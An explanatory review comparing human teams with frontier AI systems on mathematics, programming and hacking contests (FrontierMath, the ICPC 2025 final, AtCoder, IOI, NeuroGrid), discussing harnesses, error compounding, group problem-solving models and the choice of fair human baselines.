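# Human teams against frontier AI systems: which reasoning and judgment tasks people still win

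## What these studies compare

Since 2025, several researchers, contest organisers and AI companies have given leading AI systems and groups of people the same hard problems and published both scores. People came out ahead in some comparisons and behind in others. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, a university championship, while the best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025). In November 2025 the best human team in a hacking contest solved all 36 challenges, while the best team working with AI agents solved 32, according to a report by the organiser, Hack The Box (*AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*).

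Both results can be true because the problems and the contestants differed. OpenAI's software competed on its own, whereas the AI teams in the hacking contest had people directing the agents.

### Who is on each side

A human team is two or more people who work on one task and submit one joint answer. At the programming final, a team is three students with one computer. Arizona State University (ASU), which sent a team to the 2025 final, describes one student typing in the last two minutes while the other two leaned over his shoulder and checked the screen.

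A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a task, used for comparison with an AI system's score on the same task. The group may be a team, a set of individuals or a sample of the whole population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. By contrast, the 139 student teams in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) had all advanced through earlier rounds of a contest that draws on nearly 3,000 universities. A system could beat almost every adult in the representative sample and still finish last among these finalists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical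 and biological capability, asks AI developers to publish the human scores with a measure of their uncertainty, and to list any important difference between the test the people took and the test the model took.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at the time of the test, so the models the term covers change over time. In September 2025 they included GPT-5. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a teamwork experiment from November 2026, included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A human lead over GPT-5 may be of very little use in predicting how people would compare with the newer models.

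An AI system in a contest is a model plus a harness, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and memory, and checks or repeats its answers. A harness can change scores a lot. The one in *TeamLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes several AI roles, including a coordinator and a critic, discuss each step of a task before answering, and it raised GPT-5's average from 130 points to 143. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting the model with such gains to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because she now has a calculator. They still recommend scoring the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how it works and its parts may not be separable. The OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said the company's entry had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". It did have a harness by the definition above, because two models wrote solutions, one of them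 chose what to submit, and they could compile and test code in a sandbox without internet access.

An AI-only system is a model and its harness working with no human help during the test. An AI-augmented team is a group of people who work with AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) and direct them. Some entries are hard to classify. Hack The Box describes the AI teams in its contest as having a human in the loop. 0ca (2025), whose entry finished fifth among those teams, calls the same event AI-only in *Neurogrid CTF* and describes his own role as "purely supervisory". He launched the agents, watched for them to stop, and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up, but he solved nothing by hand. Deciding that the agents should keep going still contributes to a long task, so his entry is closer to the augmented teams than his label suggests.

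Purely human scores are also getting harder to find among the top teams in hacking competitions. At a 2026 competition run by the same organiser, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

### Why the length of a chain matters

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a chain of dependent steps, where an uncorrected error spoils what follows. *THOR* (2026), a paper on question answering, takes as its example the university that the author of *The Hobbit* attended. A solver has to find the author first and his university second. If the solver starts from the wrong author, the second step can go perfectly, with every sentence following sensibly from the one before, and the answer will still be wrong. (Luck can intervene. C. S. Lewis also went to Oxford, so a solver who mistook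 him for J. R. R. Tolkien would get the point.)

The chance of a right answer after *N* steps is *p*^*N* if each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, steps fail independently, nobody corrects errors, and every step has to be right. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses the same assumptions to show that accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. A solver who is right 98% of the time on each step gets through 10 steps without an error 82% of the time, 50 steps 36% of the time, and 100 steps 13% of the time. One who is right 99% of the time on each step gets through 50 steps 61% of the time. So a wide gap between people and machines on a long task can come from a difference of one percentage point on each step.

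The formula leaves out that real solvers check their work. If a check after each step passes every correct step and catches nine out of ten wrong ones, and the solver redoes whatever the check rejects, the error rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The 50-step chain then succeeds about 90% of the time, and the solver redoes roughly one step in the whole chain.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a general version. If the check rejects any single attempt with probability at most ρ, the solver may try each step *R* times, and an accepted step is wrong with probability at most α, then the whole chain comes out right with probability at least

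[(1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α)]^*N*.

The paper's hypothetical task has 100 steps. The check rejects half of all attempts, and two in 10,000 accepted steps are wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the whole task still succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. In the formula, more tries reduce ρ^*R*, the chance of running out of attempts, but don't change α, the share of accepted steps that are wrong. A check that lets a certain kind of mistake through will keep doing so however often the solver tries again.

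A solver can fix some of those cases by backtracking, for example by noticing at step 30 that something does not fit and going back to repair step 12. Liu and colleagues do not count such repairs in their guarantee, so a solver who can make them may do better than the bound. Both sides in these contests can check and backtrack. On a human team, two students can read over the third one's shoulder. Google DeepMind's entry at the programming final used several agents that each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised after seeing all the attempts, as Lin and Cheng describe.

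The 36% also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state through a long series of operations, and found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. Clustered errors spoil fewer chains than the same number spread evenly, which would put the true figure above 36%. But the researchers also fitted a model in which the error rate rises as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, which is well behind today's best models, they use a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point per step. At that rate, a solver who starts at 2% error would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 10% of the time. Across twelve models, accuracy on their permutation puzzles was 17–42% when the models reasoned in text alone and 76–94%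 when they could use a program for the exact tracking.

Models may also check their work less than they appear to. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested a small reasoning model and suggested that researchers had overstated its ability to correct itself. Whether the model's final answer was right depended closely on whether its first step pointed to the right answer, and it wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one. Larger and newer models may do better, but a long transcript alone is weak evidence that a model has verified anything.

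### Tasks without an answer key

Contextual judgment means choosing well when the right answer depends on facts the task does not state, and when experts may disagree. For example, a café owner's coffee supplier might raise its price from €20 to €22 a kilo while a rival offers to sell at the old price. Her best choice depends on whether the old supplier gave her credit during a bad winter, whether the rival can deliver in December, and whether she plans to sell the café in the spring. Two experienced managers who knew all of this might still advise her differently.

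A checkable task is one whose answer a program or a fixed key can mark right or wrong. An example from the same café is calculating how much she would save in a year by switching if she buys 50 kilos a month. The only correct answer is €1,200.

The compounding arithmetic applies to the second kind of question. Guo and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with a single correct state, where any deviation counts as failure. They make no prediction for open-ended work, where many outputs are acceptable. A business plan with one weak step out of ten, for example, may still be good.

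Some tasks need graders to judge how good an answer is. Wang and colleagues built tasks that combine long chains of steps with judgment. Each task gives a future scenario, on a topic such as biosecurity, and asks for six outputs in order, from a list of challenges to a full action plan, with each step depending on earlier answers. Two of the 15 trained experts they recruited scored each response, and a third stepped in when the first two disagreed too much. On tasks like these, a narrow lead may come from the grading as easily as from the answers. No human team attempted the tasks, and the "team" in the paper's title consists of AI roles, so the scores compare only AI set-ups with one another.

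### Three ways to build the comparison

The strongest design is the same-rules contest, in which people and AI systems work on the same problems under the same limits. The programming final and the hacking contest both took this form, though the conditions never match completely. Lin and Cheng report that Google DeepMind's system worked remotely, started ten minutes after the students and had the same five hours. They add that the organisers confirmed its solutions but did not validate the system that produced them. The claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* that OpenAI's entry faced the same conditions as the students also comes from the company itself. In addition, each team of three students shared one keyboard, while the software can pursue several solutions at once.

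Scores also depend on the number of tries. When Liu and colleagues gave eight reasoning models pairs of mathematics problems, the models solved both problems in a single run 8.2% of the time on average. When one fully correct run out of up to 128 counted as success, the average was 33.3%. A contest that allows repeated submissions therefore favors entrants who can make more of them, though any penalties in the rules limit this advantage.

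Comparisons with past human scores are far more common. Researchers set each new model's benchmark result beside a score that people got earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this on a large scale. It gives the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. By that measure, models have reached or passed the human level on several long-running tests, including ImageNet for recognising images and MMLU for general knowledge. The method is inexpensive and lets readers follow progress over many years. But the people took the test only once, perhaps with different tools and less time, while developers can try again with every release.

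Benchmarks also become less reliable with age. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers end up in a model's training data, and saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford HAI also cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid. A model that has memorised the answer key can get credit for a question even when the official answer is wrong, while an honest human would do so only by luck.

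A third approach gives AI systems problems that people have already solved. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), published in China Science Daily, covers a mathematics test in which ten researchers each contributed a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. The best AI system solved six of the ten. Keeping the solutions unpublished guards well against contamination. However, the human score is ten out of ten by construction, because only problems that their contributors had solved could enter the test. This is a selection effect, a gap produced by how the problems or people were chosen and not by ability. The test can show which known results a machine can reproduce, but not how many of the ten problems another mathematician or team would have solved in the same time. The headline of Husain (2026), *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, suggests a match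 between two sides.

Those mathematicians also worked as individuals, each on a separate problem. Many "humans win" headlines are based on individuals too, as are some of the machine victories. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* that OpenAI's system placed sixth among 330 entrants at an informatics olympiad, where every contestant works alone. Individual scores are a poor guide to how a group would do, since teammates can catch each other's errors but can also get in each other's way. Each result below is therefore labeled by whether the people worked alone or as a team. Skillprint did test groups, in a cooperative video game that human-only teams finished 84% of the time and AI-only teams 14%. However, the human figure comes from just 25 games, and the company published it in a press release for its own evaluation platform.

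## Average team, best team, or all teams together

### What a group adds

A group can beat its members without any teamwork. Suppose four people each have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle and work in separate rooms. The chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or 24%, so at least one of them succeeds 76% of the time. For *N* people who each succeed with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one finds the answer is

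*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, applied this formula to Shaw's 1932 experiment, which social scientists often cited as evidence that discussion improves problem-solving. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. But groups of four should do better than individuals even if their members never speak. Three of the 21 individuals solved a puzzle about ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would solve it, and three of the five did. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, the formula predicts 33%, and two of the five groups succeeded. With so few groups, chance could easily explain the differences between the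 predicted and actual results.

The formula failed on the remaining puzzle, in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river. No individual solved it, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three did. Lorge and Solomon therefore tried a second model, in which a puzzle has stages and different members can solve different stages. Shaw's records gave them some reason to think this happened. On the jealous husbands' puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, while none of the groups did.

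Splitting a problem this way helps a group. If the four people with a 30% chance face two equally hard stages, each has a 55% chance of passing a given stage. The group passes a stage if any member does, which happens 96% of the time, so it passes both stages 92% of the time, compared with 76% when one person has to solve the whole puzzle alone. Lorge and Solomon chose some of the abilities in their model by hand to match Shaw's results, so the good fit shows only that pooled ability could explain those results.

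Both models assume that a group submits the right answer once its members have found it, but real groups often don't. *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (Steiner, 1966) argues that a group's achievement depends on its task and on its members' relevant resources, motivation and coordination. Steiner later called the shortfall from what the members' abilities would allow "process loss". In a team of mathematicians, the student with the right idea may be too shy to argue for it, or two people may spend an hour on the same calculation. Teams of AI agents can also fail to make full use of their best member.

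Process loss shrinks when people can easily recognise a right answer. Few people can find the factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm 89 × 97 once someone proposes it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", because one member with the right answer is enough to convince the group. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, linked it to problems whose answers people can demonstrate to be correct within a shared system such as mathematics. No such demonstration exists for the café owner's choice of supplier, so the most confident adviser may win.

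Groups can do better than their best member would have done alone. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to match ten letters to ten numbers by proposing equations and getting feedback on each guess. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working separately. Groups of two did worse than the larger groups, and a fourth or fifth member brought no further gain. Time may also matter. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* tested people on finding rules behind evidence. In its first experiment, four-person groups recognised correct hypotheses only about as well as the second-best of four individuals, but they matched the best in the second experiment, which gave them more evidence and more time.

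### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a collection of original, very hard mathematics problems that a program can mark. The answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Teammates can't tell whether such an answer is correct by looking at it, and have to follow the reasoning behind it. A member with the right answer may therefore find it harder to convince the team than with the factors of 8,633, which anyone can check by multiplying.

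In 2025 Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, held a competition at MIT to see how well people would do on it. According to its report *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Participants qualified by showing exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. Most teams had roughly equal numbers of undergraduates and subject specialists.

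Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. Seven were "general" problems that strong undergraduates could solve, and 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Participants could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. They competed against OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium reasoning setting, the best AI system on FrontierMath at the time, which had one attempt at each problem.

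| Score | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 5 | 22% |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

The model solved about half a problem more than the average team, one fewer than the best team score, and three fewer than all teams together, where a problem counts as solved if at least one team solved it. At least one human team also solved each of the model's five problems. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

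Epoch AI regards the average team and the model as roughly level, given such small numbers. The best team's result also calls for caution, since the top score among eight teams contains some luck. If eight of the 23 problems were solvable and every team had a 55% chance of solving each of those eight, the average team would solve 4.4 problems, as in the competition, and the top score would typically be six. The real teams may have differed in ability, but equally good teams would have produced much the same scores.

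The eight teams together solved 35% of the problems, which is surprisingly low. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, Lorge and Solomon's formula, with teams in place of *N* people, would give 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%. The teams produced about 35 correct answers in total, all on the same eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of those. No team solved any of the other 15.

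Most of the solved problems seem to have required little specialist knowledge. Epoch AI looked separately at the eight problems that its authors had rated as needing an undergraduate background or less. The average team and o4-mini each solved about half of them, and the pooled teams solved six (75%). The pooled teams, about 40 people working for an afternoon, solved only two of the 15 more specialised problems. Adding more teams of the same kind would probably have raised the pooled score only slowly.

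### Adjusting for expertise, difficulty and time

None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, so Epoch AI considers 19% a slight underestimate of what a well-staffed team would score. It considers 35% too generous because people had up to eight tries at each problem and the model had one. It estimates human performance on the competition at 20–30%.

The choice of problems, however, favoured people. The organisers chose problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants' fields, because they wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. They thought it very likely that AI systems were already ahead of people on the whole of FrontierMath, which runs from number theory to differential geometry, if knowledge counted.

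The competition also had a larger share of problems from Tier 3, the research-level tier, than FrontierMath as a whole, about 70% compared with 40%. Epoch AI reweighted the scores to match the full benchmark's mix, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. It therefore proposed 30–50% as the most informative human baseline.

This range is not very reliable. Tier 2, the graduate-level tier, makes up 40% of the full benchmark but only three problems (13%) in the competition, so after reweighting each of those problems counts for about 13 percentage points. Epoch AI itself doubted the method, because the same reweighting would give o4-mini 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the average team would score about 15% and the pooled teams about 27%.

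There was no numerical correction for time. A team of four had 18 person-hours and a team of five had 22.5. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field multiple hours. If that means three hours, a team of four could finish at most six problems, the top of the teams' usual range, even if its members divided the work perfectly and never got stuck. The model needed 5–20 minutes per problem. The organisers thought that people might do much better with more time, and cited related work on machine learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off.

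The prizes may also have affected the scores. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each subject area in which they solved something. First place was worth $1,000. Teams therefore had a reason to work on algebraic geometry while an easier problem was still open, but the published percentages count every problem equally.

The answer key may also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the 23 competition problems contained errors at the same rate, about ten would have needed correction or removal, although not every error changes the answer. With a wrong key, a team or model could lose a point it had earned. The average team and o4-mini were only half a problem apart, so one such error could change their order.

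### Which human score to use

The average team's result is the relevant one when deciding whether to give a problem to one AI system or one team of this kind, because it shows what a typical team would deliver. The fair comparison is with the average of single AI runs. On that measure, people and o4-mini did about equally well in 2025 on problems chosen to suit the people.

The best team's score matters if the aim is to match top performers, and it is informative when the same team keeps coming first. The winner of a one-off contest is known only after marking, and might get average results on the next problem. The best score also tends to rise with the number of entrants, which favors the side with more entrants.

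The pooled score shows whether anyone in the field could solve a problem. Few people could get that result in practice, because if eight teams hand in four different answers to a new question, someone still has to work out which is right. The FrontierMath organisers could skip that step because they had an answer key. Where answers are easy to check, a client could get the pooled result by hiring all eight teams, which would take about 180 person-hours in this case.

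AI systems also do better with repeated attempts. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29% of the problems, eight runs together solved 43%, and all 32 solved 46%. If the runs had been independent, as the formula assumes, together they would have solved nearly every problem. Instead, like the human teams, they mostly succeeded on the same ones. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

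Mixing different systems helped more than repeating one. All the runs that Epoch AI had collected, from several models, solved 57% of the problems at least once. ChatGPT Agent accounted for 14 problems that no other system had solved, probably because it alone could search the web. That is a reason to expect more from a team of specialists in different fields than from eight copies of the same mixed team. (Some scores on puzzle benchmarks also pool several models, and they need the same label.)

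A pooled human score should be compared with a pooled AI score from the same number of attempts. The 2025 competition compared eight human attempts with one from the model. On the full benchmark, 20 runs of o4-mini together solved 33% of problems, against 19% for the single run mentioned above, though the settings may have differed. A similar gain in the competition would have raised the model's score from five problems to eight or nine, level with the eight teams' combined score.

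The size of each attempt also matters. When the researcher in the 2025 experiment gave GPT-5 ten times the usual token budget (the limit on how much text it may read and write), its score on a single run rose from 25% to 29%. Measuring effort by elapsed time favors software that can work on all 23 problems at once. Person-hours and machine time are hard to convert, so money may be the best common unit. If mathematicians cost $100 an hour, for example, a team of five would have cost $2,250 for the afternoon, or about $98 per problem. Organizers could give an AI system the same $98 per problem and let its developer decide whether to spend it on one long attempt or many short ones. Human teams could also get a fixed sum and decide whether a problem was worth another hour.

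### FrontierMath since 2025

Epoch AI predicted in its 2025 write-up that AI systems would clearly exceed the 30–50% human range by the end of that year. This was slightly too early, as the best single run on Tiers 1–3 still scored 29% in October 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in the first half of 2026, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

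Progress was even faster on Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into a question that a program could mark. The best model at launch scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in each of two runs and 17% for the two combined. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

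On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Some of the jump from 38% may come from the corrections, since Epoch AI fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven others. But GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the same corrected set, so most of the later rise must come from better models. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* appears to be the same result rounded.

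量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The score on Tier 4 is now 100% when pooled over many models and many runs. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was quite close to his own.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which raises the question of contamination. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. In Tiers 1–3, the model scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic developed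 Claude Fable 5, so that model's scores are further evidence that high results don't depend on OpenAI's access.

The 2025 competition result is out of date. Even its most generous human figure, the reweighted and pooled 52%, is far below what one model achieved on Tiers 1–3 a year later. If the same people competed again for one afternoon, every team would almost certainly lose heavily.

Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that nobody had solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The human score was zero when the test began because the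 set included only open problems.

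## Timed contests with checkable answers

Epoch AI's mathematics competition was a one-off event for about 40 people. The ICPC programming championship is annual, and its finalists know the format well from earlier rounds and have strong reasons to do their best.

### The 2025 programming final

At the World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, with one computer per team. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* explains that students submit a program for each problem, and the judging software runs it on hidden test cases. There is no partial credit. After a rejection, the team learns only the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that was too slow, according to a commenter in a discussion started by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers.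 That makes it hard to reconstruct the hidden tests through repeated submissions.

Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest until the team solved it. The totals on the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) also include 20 minutes for every rejected attempt at a problem the team later solved.

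| Entrant | Problems solved, out of 12 | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5 and an experimental model) | 12 | 20 |
| St. Petersburg State University, first | 11 | 21 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 |
| University of Tokyo, second | 10 | 11 |
| Average of the 139 teams | 6.4 | 13.5 |

OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first try and needed nine tries for the hardest one, according to the OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes. Nine tries is not unusual for a student team either. The University of Illinois tried one problem 16 times and never solved it.

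St. Petersburg finished ahead of Gemini only because it solved its eleventh problem in minute 298 of 300. Without that solution, the team would have had ten problems and a total time of 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won with ten problems in 1,116 minutes. Gemini also solved ten, in 677 minutes, so it would have ranked first against the student teams instead of second.

The pooled human score was also 11, because the only problem St. Petersburg missed was Problem C, which no team solved. The task was to set the ducts in a network so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. According to Lin and Cheng, Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a priority value, a weight for how much its filling counts.

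The weights help because the slowest reservoir determines when all of them are full. If the reservoirs are the same size, the task is to make the smallest inflow as large as possible. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, allows a solver to turn this round:

largest possible smallest inflow = smallest, over all choices of weights, of the largest weighted total inflow.

Dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the best duct settings for any fixed weights. The next step is to find the weights that make this best total as small as possible. The totals form a bowl-shaped curve, so a program can find the bottom by repeatedly discarding a third of the range where it cannot lie. Gemini solved the problem within half an hour.

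A student who missed the step from reservoirs to weights would have had nothing useful to program. But only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for Problem C, once each, and St. Petersburg was not among them. Teams with easier problems left have good reason to skip the hardest one. No team solved it, but that result shows only what students do in five hours with one computer, not how many of them could have solved it in a day.

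### How similar the conditions were

The AI systems had the same problems, time limit and judging as the students, but VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* notes that they technically did not compete alongside the student teams. According to commenters in the Codeforces discussion, Google's system worked remotely, and OpenAI's used a special AI test environment connected to the local judge. One commenter quoted an announcement that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and complained that this gave OpenAI more freedom than Google had.

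Neither company said how much computing power it used, and nobody outside the companies knows how many candidate programs the systems tested before submitting. Three students sharing one keyboard can test only a few.

Working in parallel also distorts the time totals. If ten problems each take 30 minutes, a team that solves them one after another finishes them at minutes 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300, for a total of 1,650 minutes. A system that starts all ten at once finishes each at minute 30, for a total of 300, even though it is no faster on any problem. After 45 minutes, Gemini had solved eight problems and St. Petersburg four, and part of that difference must come from the team having to share one keyboard. Gemini's lower total time, 677 minutes against Tokyo's 1,116, is therefore poor evidence that it thinks faster.

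The number of problems solved is a better measure, because anyone can run the submitted programs and see whether they work. OpenAI's 12 out of 12 is therefore solid evidence of what its system could produce in five hours. The typical finalist's team solved about half as many.

### Programming contests in 2026

No 2026 final has taken place. ICPC originally planned to hold it in Dubai on 15–20 November 2026, according to the Zawya press release *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*. ICPC's website now gives the dates as 4–9 April 2027, without explaining the change. The press release also lists Google and OpenAI among the contest's long-term sponsors. Sponsorship gives the organisers a reason to be generous to them about the conditions and publicity, though it can't change an automatic judge's verdict.

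The students seem unlikely to win in Dubai. Against a system that solves every problem, a team can at best tie on the number solved, and it would then lose on total time if the system works on all the problems at once.

Other contests admitted AI-only systems in 2026, but their human contestants worked alone. The closest match in difficulty was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, an annual event in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. Problems in its algorithm division have exact answers, like those in the ICPC. In its heuristic division, contestants try to get the best possible score on a problem that has no practical exact solution, such as finding an efficient schedule. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's entry in the heuristic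 division in 2025, when OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

A year later OpenAI won both divisions against 12 finalists. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to suit people, but Dębiak guessed that the human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI system's score. The Decoder reports that in the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. Even with their answers pooled, the 12 finalists would have solved only three of the problems.

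The system struggled more than its developers expected. Two problems held it up for hours, and it solved the last one late in the seven-hour contest. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, had no internet access and ran in a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. He added that OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, but it is hard to attribute a 4,000-point margin to that.

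An Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The top contestant scored 498.27, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The problems were new, so the system is unlikely to have seen them in training.

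Nvidia trained this model for competitive programming and adapted it to this particular contest, whereas OpenAI says it entered general models. The paper also shows how much a harness can contribute to such a result. On the 2025 IOI problems, special training raised a smaller Nvidia model's score from 130 points to 291. A harness that repeatedly wrote, tested and improved varied solutions added more than the training did, raising the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

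Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 programmers with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, puts the cost of the four-hour contest at about $1,300. AtCoder runs such contests regularly and a company can enter many of them, so winning one is weaker evidence than winning an annual final. The cost figure is useful because larger companies rarely publish theirs.

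A three-person team might do better than its best member on these problems, especially when there are too many for one person to finish. But the teams would need to find far more than the 12 AtCoder finalists found combined. People had lost their lead on automatically judged programming problems by the summer of 2026.

### NeuroGrid, the 2025 hacking contest

The main published case of human teams finishing ahead of teams with AI agents is NeuroGrid, a cybersecurity contest that Hack The Box organised in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours for 36 challenges in nine areas, including forensics and secure coding, at four levels of difficulty. In contests of this kind, a team proves it has solved a challenge by submitting a "flag", a hidden piece of text that software can check.

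Hack The Box registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams, and 958 of the human-only teams and 120 of the AI teams attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams connected their agents to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other software, and people oversaw the agents to varying degrees.

For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did. A ratio of 2 means that an AI team was twice as likely to solve the challenge. The company repeated the calculation for the highest-ranked teams only.

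| Teams compared | Human-only teams | AI teams | Ratio of solve rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with at least one attempt | 958 | 120 | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | about 240 | 30 | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | about 96 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | about 48 | 6 | 1.69 |

The team counts below the first row are based on the assumption that the company took the top share of each side separately. If it did, the figure for elite AI teams depends on six teams.

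Hack The Box interprets the falling ratio as a sign that the best people already have most of the skills AI provides. That may be true, but the ratio would tend to fall anyway as human solve rates rise. If half of the strongest human teams solve a challenge, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every AI team solves it. If only one in 20 weaker teams solves it, the ratio can reach 20.

AI teams were 2.40 times as likely as human teams to solve a typical very easy challenge, 3.89 times as likely to solve a medium one and 2.97 times as likely to solve a hard one. AI teams still led on hard challenges, but Hack The Box describes the decline from medium to hard as evidence of a ceiling on what AI can do.

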